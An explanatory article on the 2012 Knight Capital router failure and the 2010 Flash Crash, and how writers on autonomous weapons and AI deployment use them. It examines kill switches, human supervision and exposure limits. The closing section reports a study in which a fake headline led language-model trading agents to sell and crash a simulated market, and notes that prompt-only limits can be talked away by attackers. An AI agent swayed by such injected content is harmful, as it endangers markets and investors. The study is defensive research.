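# The 2012 Knight Capital trading loss as an example in writing on AI risk

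## What happened at Knight Capital in 2012 and in the Flash Crash of 2010?

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, when faulty order-routing software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes. Although the software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, writers on autonomous weapons, AI safety and AI governance cite the loss as evidence that an automated system can do serious damage before people stop it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compares it to a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. Writers often mention the loss together with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour.

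Most of the reliable detail about Knight comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, which published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying those findings, so no court tested them. The SEC drew a similar lesson to the one AI writers draw, that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

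### The router and its leftover code

Knight's main business was market making. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) explained that the firm paid retail brokers to send it ordinary investors' orders, which its algorithms then tried to trade at a profit. In 2011 and 2012, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

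Knight used an order router called SMARS to send those orders that had to go to exchanges. The router received a "parent" order from elsewhere in Knight's systems and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available and where. For example, it might split a parent order to buy 1,000 shares into five child orders for 200 each. Such a router has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops buying when the parent order is filled.

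SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as child orders went through, and Power Peg stopped sending orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so they could use it for another application, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg, but nothing went wrong for seven years because nobody was using it.

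Knight's failure began with its preparations for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for handling small investors' orders that was due to open on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's activation flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, to switch on the new function. This was safe only if Knight had removed the old Power Peg code from every server.

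From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and no one did. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it activated Power Peg without its counter.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of the fault came before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., after some customers had sent orders for the early session, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived, so the retellings that sometimes treat them as ignored alarms are a little unfair to the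 recipients. The SEC nonetheless counted the messages as a chance to find the fault in time, and noted that nobody used them to diagnose it after the opening.

At 9:30, seven of the servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares had already been traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

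The defective code processed 212 customer orders, known as parent orders. They produced over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. This was nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second over the 45 minutes. (The press release accompanying the SEC's order refers to "more than 4 million orders" (SEC, 2013), as do some later accounts, but the SEC's order gives 4 million as the number of executions and uses "millions" for the orders.) Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also about $3.15 billion short in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

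Knight's trading also moved the market. In 37 stocks, the price shifted by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A day after the event, Fortune reported that other firms' computers had detected the burst of activity and begun trading too. It guessed that the cause was a botched attempt by Knight to get around the exchange's new system.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position build up in an internal account, the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to an open customer order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one was coming from. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits that applied, and gave late and inaccurate information when volumes were high.

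The technology team was mainly responsible for finding the fault, and worked on it while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they suspected the new code and took the natural first step of going back to the previous version on the seven servers where the new code was working. This made the problem worse because the previous version contained Power Peg, and further parent orders now triggered it on those servers too. Knight had disabled the faulty code by 10:15, according to Fortune.

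### The missing controls

The SEC's case was mainly that Knight had broken the market access rule, rather than that a technician had made a mistake. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight had several such controls in the systems that fed SMARS, but very few between SMARS and the exchanges. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it, a check that would have shown the discrepancy almost immediately. One price control existed, but it did not cover orders that customers had sent before the opening for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this type.

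Knight's limits on its exposure were also ineffective. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, where billions of dollars in positions accumulated on 1 August, but had not linked the account to any control that could block further orders once the firm's total exposure grew too large.

Knight also lacked an adequate kill switch, a manual or automatic way to immediately halt the activity of one firm or machine. It had no procedure for halting its router, SMARS, when the router itself behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no equivalent.

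Knight had a different kind of warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for reacting only to "the exact problem at hand".

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the market access rule.

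### What the loss came to, and what became of the firm

Many accounts put the loss at $440 million. This figure comes from Knight Capital Group (2012), which announced on 2 August, the day after the event, that it had traded out of the whole erroneous position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". Headlines repeated the number, including The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), and writers kept using it after the firm had revised it. In its third-quarter results that October, Knight Capital Group (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million including related costs. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* pointed out the change, but few later writers seem to have noticed. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" fits the total with related costs, although its order describes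 the sum as a loss on the positions alone.

The loss drained Knight's capital, and customers and trading partners lost confidence in the firm. Knight Capital Group (2012) said the resulting liquidity crisis would have threatened its ability to keep operating. Knight survived, mostly at its existing shareholders' expense, because six investors put in $400 million on 6 August, within a week of the loss. Knight Capital Group (2012) named them as Jefferies, Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel Financial and TD Ameritrade. They received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* put their stake at 73 percent.

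In December 2012, Knight agreed to merge with GETCO, an electronic trading firm that had helped rescue it. KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013) announced the completion of the deal on 1 July 2013. The trading error brought Knight close to bankruptcy but, contrary to some accounts, did not bankrupt it.

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash, by contrast, no single firm's software had broken. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published the official report at the end of September 2010. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

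Investors were already nervous on 6 May 2010, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes passages from the report whose main criticism is that the algorithm took no account of price or time. A human seller would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the algorithm slowed down only if trading volume fell.

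Volume went up. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) defines as firms whose computers trade within thousandths or millionths of a second. Such firms do not want to hold much for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report as saying that they sold "aggressively". The high-frequency traders also bought from and resold to one another, which the report likened to passing a hot potato. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The sell algorithm responded to this volume by putting more contracts up for sale, even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

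Buyers were in fact disappearing. Orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to roughly 1,000 within about four more minutes. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, gave these figures in a speech two weeks after the report, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). The E-mini fell 5 percent in five minutes.

A five-second pause in trading halted the fall. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all E-mini trades, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and soon began to climb. The safeguard was a form of circuit breaker, a rule by which an exchange halts trading when prices move too far too fast. Unlike a kill switch, which acts on one participant, a circuit breaker stops everyone in the market it covers. The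 exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere.

Many individual shares hit their lowest prices while the E-mini was already recovering. Trading firms told the SEC that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they were hitting their own risk limits, or they suspected that their data was wrong. With so few buyers left, some shares and funds traded at a penny or less. Procter & Gamble was at one point down 36 percent, and Berman wondered why nobody in the whole market had spent $25 million to buy it at a 23 percent discount a minute earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges then cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60 percent or more away from the last price before the plunge, in 286 securities by the SEC's early count.

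### Disputes over the cause

The large sale is the best-known explanation, but not everyone accepts it. The market data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders priced to trade immediately. Against this, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. About half of the seller's contracts traded after 2:45, when the price was rising, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the selling pushed the price down. Berman answered that the sale affected the price indirectly and with a delay, by changing how other traders behaved. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

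The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. That counts against the idea that their algorithms malfunctioned. It does not show that they were harmless, since the same study found that market intermediaries of all kinds never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Berman took a similar view of the share market, saying that high-frequency traders had not directly caused the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

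In April 2015, five years after the crash, the US Justice Department and the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had used an automated program to do this in the E-mini on the day of the crash, and that his sell orders had contributed to the imbalance. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the fall on 6 May he caused. The 2010 staff report had explained the crash without mentioning him.

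Within months of the Flash Crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which at first paused trading in a stock when its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. These were in place when Knight's router failed. CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, credited the new breakers and clearer rules on cancelling trades with limiting the event's impact. The breakers could pause trading in a stock that was moving wildly, but they could not disconnect Knight from the market. The cancellation rules did not rescue the firm either. The TRADE reported that the New York Stock Exchange's operator reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six.

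## Why does Paul Scharre compare Knight's software to a runaway gun?

Scharre compares Knight's router to a runaway gun because both kept repeating a harmful action after the people in charge wanted it to stop. He makes the comparison in *Army of None* (2018), his book about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on such weapons. He assumes these weapons will sometimes fail, and worries mostly about how much they will destroy before somebody corrects them.

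### Damage potential

He had worked out this idea two years earlier in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, he set aside law and ethics and considered only safety. He assumed that autonomous weapons would usually work properly, then compared them with similar weapons that need a person's approval to attack.

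Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself, but a supervisor can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can see what the machine is doing and correct it in time. A thermostat works this way while its owner is out, because the owner finds out whether it kept the house warm only after coming home.

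Damage potential is Scharre's term for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task and setting are, how fast the machine acts and how long the correction takes. Scharre gives no formula, but the total is roughly the harm per action times the actions per second times the seconds until correction. For a weapon, it also depends on range and ammunition supply. A supervisor may be of little use if the machine is fast enough. Scharre's example is a self-driving car in dense traffic at motorway speed, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel is "merely the illusion of control".

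He illustrates the idea with several weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting software. One is the HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator already has in mind. Another is the Harpy, a small drone that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and destroys itself when it attacks. If the software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely than the HARM to find a wrong target, but it could hit only one. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and didn't need human approval to fire could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed approval for each shot, its operator could stop it after the first mistake.

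Scharre also points out that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every identical weapon. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one. He therefore wants militaries to add up the damage that all the weapons of one type in use at a time could do.

Scharre's main military evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in a little over a week. People were involved both times, and an operator approved the first shot. Scharre argues that human control still prevented many more accidents. That seems plausible, but the Patriots fired at only 11 targets during the campaign, so their operators had far more time to react than anyone supervising a trading system.

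Scharre uses the Flash Crash as his market example. Competing firms do not show one another their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how the algorithms will interact. A regulator can impose circuit breakers on a market, but in war nobody has the authority to call a "time out". In the paper's conclusion, he warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. Scharre does not mention Knight in the paper, although the loss was more than three years old and fits the idea of damage potential better than the Flash Crash.

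### The gun and the forest fire

In *Army of None*, Scharre explains what a runaway gun is before he first mentions Knight. When a gunner releases the trigger of a machine gun, a small metal part catches the moving mechanism and stops it. If that part is badly worn, the gun keeps firing until its ammunition runs out or someone breaks the ammunition belt, and the gunner has to keep it pointed in a safe direction. Scharre recalls a soldier at his outpost in Afghanistan who tried to take a light machine gun apart without unloading it and sent a stream of bullets across the base, though nobody died. In 2007, a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a firing range. Scharre notes that the cause was probably mechanical and that the gun was not an autonomous weapon. He argues that an autonomous weapon could do more harm because it would keep aiming as well as firing.

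Scharre says the important question is how much damage a system could do when it fails. He calls it a red herring to reply, as many do, that armies should use machines if they make fewer mistakes than people. He dismisses this reply a little too quickly, because his own 2016 definition of risk includes both the probability of a failure and its consequences, so a machine that failed rarely enough could still be the safer choice. But he is right that a low failure rate can mislead. A weapon that failed once in 10,000 encounters would cause hundreds of accidents over millions of encounters with friendly forces.

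Scharre tells the Knight story in the chapter "Bot vs. Bot". He compares Knight's loss to a runaway gun and the Flash Crash to a forest fire, with a large automated sale as the spark and high-frequency traders as the fuel. Knight's software mostly harmed Knight, while the Flash Crash spread through the whole market. This contrast is broadly fair, though Knight's error also affected other investors. The SEC found that in 75 stocks Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over five percent. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

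A failure of the forest fire kind can happen without a faulty program, or even a fast one. Scharre describes two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices based on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and with roughly one round a day, a biology book eventually cost more than $23 million. Each rule worked as written, but the combination drove the price up.

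A flash war would be this kind of forest fire. Scharre imagines rival countries' armed machines meeting in a disputed area, where an unintended shot could lead to retaliation. He gives a real example from 2013, when China flew a drone over islands that Japan also claims. Japan then said it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, and China said it would treat that as an act of war.

Scharre put the idea to two specialists. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, thought the concern was valid, but worried more about networks of machines than about any single one. She imagined Indian and Pakistani autonomous patrols on the border between the two countries, each permitted to escalate in self-defence and connected to other systems. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called automated trading a "great analogy" and agreed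 that war has no time-outs. But he was not worried about a flash war, because missiles, ships and aircraft take time to move. Even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where events can unfold in milliseconds.

Tousley's objection is a good argument against the idea of a war that is over before anyone notices. It is less reassuring about runaway guns, because having time to react helps only if people can work out what to do. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, more than twice the flight time of Tousley's missile, and spent much of it looking for the fault.

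### Errors in Scharre's account

Scharre describes the basic mechanism correctly. Knight's system did not register that its smaller orders had gone through, so it kept sending more. But he gets several details wrong. He dates the event to 31 July 2012, a day early, and he says that Knight lost money on every trade, then says a few sentences later that some trades made money.

He also says that Knight executed 3.3 billion trades worth $21 billion every day. That would make the average trade worth about $6.40, which is hardly believable for a big broker. The 3.3 billion figure makes more sense as a number of shares. The trades Knight made by mistake on 1 August averaged about 100 shares each.

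These slips do little harm to Scharre's argument, but his claim that Knight "deployed a new automated trading system" that morning matters more, because it makes the story sound like a warning about releasing untested machines. Knight had updated an existing router, and the fault lay in old code that the update had failed to replace on one server.

This also makes Knight a less straightforward example of one flaw repeated in many identical machines. The trouble began because one server differed from the other seven. It spread to them only when staff restored the old software, giving all eight the same flaw.

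Scharre writes that Knight was bankrupt within 45 minutes, but adds that investors covered its losses. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013) more accurately describes the loss as "almost bankrupting the company".

### Could anyone have stopped the router?

Scharre's most important claim about Knight's software is that there was "no way to stop it", because the developers had not installed a kill switch. He contrasts this with Aegis, the air-defence system on US warships, which has a hardware switch that cuts the power and prevents a launch.

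The SEC made a weaker claim. It faulted Knight for lacking a shutdown procedure and clear guidance on when to disconnect, which does not mean that Knight was unable to disconnect. Knight's technicians changed the software on seven servers during the incident and eventually stopped the orders, so they could presumably also have shut the servers down or cut their connection to the exchanges.

Knight's staff had understandable reasons to hesitate before turning off the router. They did not know where the unwanted positions were coming from, and most of the servers had been handling customers' orders correctly. The router normally accounted for about one percent of all trading in listed US shares, perhaps a tenth of Knight's total. Turning it off would have interrupted a good deal of legitimate business, though in hindsight the interruption would have been well worth it.

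The comparison with a gun is more accurate than the claim that nothing could stop the router. A gunner can't stop a runaway gun by releasing the trigger, but knows to break the ammunition belt. Knight could probably have stopped its router in a similar way, by disconnecting it, but had not told its staff when to do so.

In the terms of Scharre's 2016 paper, Knight's staff were on the loop rather than out of it. Senior people saw the positions growing at the opening. He warns there that a supervisor may need time to notice a failure and work out the right response, and that operators who misunderstand a complex system can make things worse. Both happened at Knight, so it is a useful example of failed supervision, even though Scharre presents it as a case in which humans could not intervene.

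### What an automatic limit could have done

Nothing enforced Knight's $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up. The SEC found that the firm's monitoring tool did not send automatic alerts about its exposure, so Knight relied on staff to watch it.

Enforcing the account's $2 million limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales came to about $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in roughly 0.8 seconds.

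The table shows the positions Knight would have accumulated at the average rate if someone or something had stopped the router sooner. The last column assumes a loss of about 7 percent of those positions, the same share that Knight actually lost.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
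| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The calculation assumes that all positions went into this account, that the limit applied to purchases and short sales added together, and that the control would have worked instantly. It also treats the rate as constant, although it varied. Positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty. If each faulty server traded at the same pace, one server would have run at no less than an eighth of the overall average rate and passed the limit within about seven seconds. Even at a tenth of the average rate, it would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

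An automatic cut-off set well above $2 million would still have saved Knight most of its loss. A limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds at the average rate, or just under seven minutes at a tenth of that rate. A $2 million limit might have been too low, because the account held positions from several sources and a strict limit might have interrupted trading on days when nothing was wrong.

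It is hard to see how a human in the loop would have helped. No one could have approved some 1,500 trades a second. A person could perhaps have reviewed each of the 212 customer orders, but the orders were genuine, and a sensible reviewer would have approved them. Knight needed a limit, set by people in advance and enforced by a machine, that would halt trading until people had investigated and decided to restart. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, similarly urged brokers to ask what would happen if each component failed and what would limit the harm.

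This remedy is harder to apply to weapons, because a ship that stops defending itself during a missile attack may sink, whereas a broker that stops trading only loses some business. Scharre accepts this problem in his 2016 paper, noting that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without approval, because an attack might come too fast for people to handle. Limiting the number of shots these systems can fire could be dangerous. A limit makes more sense for an armed drone on patrol, which can usually stop and ask for approval safely.

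### Scharre's more recent view

Scharre still uses the market comparison but no longer mentions Knight in it. He discussed the comparison at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, recorded the interview on 23 and 24 October 2025, and CNAS's announcement, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), is dated 17 December.

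In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre bases the comparison on high-frequency trading and flash crashes. He fears that militaries, like trading firms, will take people out of decisions because their rivals are getting faster, and he repeats that war has no equivalent of a market-wide pause. But he now also argues, much as Tousley does, that an exchange of missiles would still take hours and a ground invasion days or weeks, whatever software the two sides used. He thinks large-scale physical war beyond human control may be 30 or 40 years away, though he expects conflict in cyberspace to reach machine speed much sooner. He also concedes that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, though there are plenty of miscalculations.

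For disputes short of war, Scharre suggests an agreement on how countries' autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, modelled on the Cold War deal between the US and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. He also wants militaries to build in "human circuit breakers", which would limit how much an autonomous system could do before a person had to act for it to continue. He presents this as a lesson from flash crashes, but Knight's router lacked a very similar control.

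## What do writers on AI deployment take from the case?

Writers on AI deployment mostly treat Knight's loss as a lesson about a firm's internal controls, but they disagree about which control matters. Some concentrate on how much Knight had automated, and others on how it installed its software. The most useful recent work is on whether AI trading systems have a hard limit between the program and the market, which the SEC found Knight lacked.

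### Automation as a multiplier of harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to put a number on the risk that automation adds. They argue that organisations work hard to make AI systems fail less often and neglect the chance that a failure will go on to do harm. Their formula separates the two:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

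P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average cost when harm occurs. The formula follows from basic probability theory if harm comes only from failures and the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails.

They illustrate the formula with an imaginary lender that handles 1,000 loan applications a month. Its AI system mishandles 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85 percent of failures go through without anyone stepping in, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. If human reviewers catch 85 percent of the failures, the expected loss drops to $225. The formula suits this example because a real lender makes many similar decisions and could count how many go wrong.

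Knight offers only one bad morning. Srivastava and Sah set its automation level at 0.9 and estimate its maximum exposure at $500 million. They then put the actual loss where the expected loss should go:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a P(F) of about 0.98, and they conclude that failure was nearly certain "per deployment event", meaning each time Knight installed new software.

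That doesn't follow, because an expected loss is an average over all deployments, including the ones that go well, whereas $440 million is what a single failure cost. The table keeps their 0.9 and $500 million and changes only the true probability of failure.

| True probability of failure per deployment | Expected loss per deployment | P(F) calculated after one $440 million loss |
|---|---:|---:|
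| 1 in 10,000 | $45,000 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | $4.5 million | 0.98 |
| 98 in 100 | $441 million | 0.98 |

The calculation would give the same result for a very careful firm and a hopeless one once each had lost $440 million. Telling them apart would require knowing how many deployments each had made without such a loss. If P(F) were 0.98, each deployment would have an 88 percent chance of causing harm, and Knight would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of completing ten without harm.

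Later in their paper, Srivastava and Sah say that turning counts of harm into rates requires "denominators", meaning the number of deployments that the incidents came from. They also want firms to record near misses, so that researchers can measure how often systems fail separately from how often failures do damage, but they don't apply either idea to Knight.

The inputs are also doubtful. The $440 million is Knight's first estimate of its loss, and with the SEC's figure of $460 million, the same calculation gives an impossible probability of 1.02. The calculation also uses the automation level, 0.9, as the probability that a failure causes harm, though Srivastava and Sah describe that probability as "near 1". The 0.9 looks wrong even as an automation level, because their rule is to take the highest of a system's scores on three scales, and a system that makes its own decisions scores 1 on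 the first.

Using $500 million is also a mistake because it is an estimated maximum, and the formula needs an average loss. Even as a maximum, it is low. At Knight's average rate of loss, about four more minutes would have taken the total past $500 million.

They also estimate what better practice would have saved. With stronger oversight, they assume that only 15 percent of failures would cause harm, which gives an expected loss of $74 million. With better testing, they assume a P(F) of 0.1, which gives an expected loss of $45 million. Both savings follow directly from these assumptions. They conclude that Knight should have spent more on deployment controls and less on the accuracy of its model, although the router had no AI model.

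A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't account well for speed. As part of the stronger oversight, Srivastava and Sah propose kill switches that act within five minutes. At Knight, such a switch would have made the harm smaller, perhaps $50 million instead of $460 million, but no less likely, because the bad orders began at the opening. Yet when Srivastava and Sah calculate the effect of more automation, they hold the severity of harm fixed.

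They do list the link between automation and severity as an open question, and they expect failures to accumulate in AI agents, which take series of actions on their own. Such accumulation mostly explains Knight's loss. Scharre's idea of damage potential is rougher, but it describes the case better because it includes the time until someone corrects the failure.

The distinction behind the formula is still useful. A second technician checking the servers would have made the failure less likely, and comparing the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it would have kept the failure small. Knight took neither measure, although it could have taken either one alone.

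### Deployment discipline

In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) use Knight to argue for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program does what it is supposed to do. They write about software in general, not AI. They list Knight among 16 costly failures, along with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and call Knight's failure "a systemic breakdown of software engineering principles". They want firms that run high-stakes financial systems to follow published standards for checking software and managing changes to it.

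The diagnosis is fair, but formal verification only partly fits the Knight case. A proof applies to a particular program, and Knight's new program worked, but the trouble came from a server that didn't have it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that verification mostly deals with programs and that they focus on programs too.

Verification could have helped in 2005, when Knight's programmers moved Power Peg's counter. Anyone trying to prove that child orders could never exceed the parent order would have found that this was no longer true. But someone would have had to do that work on code the firm no longer used. An automatic check that all eight servers had the same version would have taken much less work and caught the deployment mistake before the market opened.

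Bernardi and colleagues also describe a comparable 2025 outage at Google Cloud. Google had released new code one region at a time, a standard precaution, but the faulty part didn't run until a later policy change triggered it, so the gradual release didn't expose the fault. Knight had also installed its code in stages, and this revealed no problem before 1 August.

Google had built in a "red button" for quickly undoing the change. Recovery began in less than an hour and was complete within a few hours. Knight's staff also tried to undo their change, but this spread Power Peg to seven more servers. Quickly restoring the previous version helps only if that version is safe under current conditions, which Knight's was not.

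The same chapter shows how details of the Knight story change in retelling. Bernardi and colleagues call Power Peg a "dormant test module", but it was a function that Knight had used until 2003. They also write that Knight installed the code by hand and, in the same sentence, that "the deployment script failed silently". In the SEC's account, a technician missed a server and nobody checked.

This changes the lesson somewhat, because a firm whose script fails without warning seems to need better tools, while a firm that misses a server seems to need a written procedure and a second person to check the work. Srivastava and Sah make a similar error when they write that Knight deployed "new trading software containing a configuration error", which puts the fault in the new code. None of these errors is serious by itself, but they all shift some of the blame from Knight's procedures to its software.

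*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) classifies the Knight loss as a data problem. The case is the first of six real-world failures in the chapter on data quality, lineage and provenance, which covers whether data is fit for use, where it came from and what has happened to it since.

The flag on the 212 customer orders could reasonably count as bad data, even though the orders were genuine, because seven servers processed it one way and the eighth another. The programmers might have known not to reuse the flag if they'd had a record of what it meant in each version of the software.

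Elsewhere in the book, Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system may use, from "action control", which governs what it may do and applies at the moment it acts. This distinction suits Knight better, because the firm's router was authorized to see the orders it received but lacked a control on the orders it sent.

### Missing limits in AI trading agents

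The closest current equivalents to Knight's router are trading agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents read news and market data, decide what to trade and, in some products, place the orders themselves. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. They reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had public code, and examined that code.

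Wang and Saxena compare Knight with two other market accidents. In April 2013, somebody posted a false report from a news organisation's hijacked Twitter account. The weakness was an unverified source: automated traders reacted before anyone had checked the report, and $136 billion of market value disappeared within minutes. Wang and Saxena class the Flash Crash as a cascade, in which traders responded correctly to what they saw but together made a shock worse. They call Knight "a robustness failure with no attacker", and it didn't depend on other firms' machines.

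This classification is better than the usual pairing of Knight with the Flash Crash because it points to different remedies. Knight needed something outside its trading program that could stop the orders. Checking the news or better understanding how other firms' algorithms behave would not have helped.

Wang and Saxena found that none of the seven code releases enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule for exiting a position once it has lost a set amount) outside the language model. Asking the model to respect a limit is much weaker, because the model can make a mistake or an attacker can persuade it to ignore the limit. However, none of the releases included code for sending orders to a market, so anyone who wanted to trade with them would have to add that code and could add limits at the same time.

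They also draw a parallel between Power Peg and unused code in two of the releases. ContestTrade includes a contest mechanism that its main program never calls. FinMem's programmers have disabled a cautious trading mode by turning its code into a comment, which the computer ignores. The parallel is weak because an incoming order could still activate Power Peg, whereas no order can activate a comment. The problem in FinMem is a missing protection rather than a hidden danger.

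Their finding about emergency stops is more relevant. None of the 15 papers described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. One design, TradingAgents, takes more than 240 seconds to make a decision. At its average rate, Knight's router would have accumulated about $590 million of unwanted positions in that time. An agent this slow couldn't decide on 1,500 trades a second itself, but it would also be too slow to supervise a program that trades at that rate.

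Wang and Saxena also tested what such controls might achieve. They measured how three language models traded a position, then filled a simulated market with agents that traded the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and with 400 agents this crashed the market in every run. In another experiment, with no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent.

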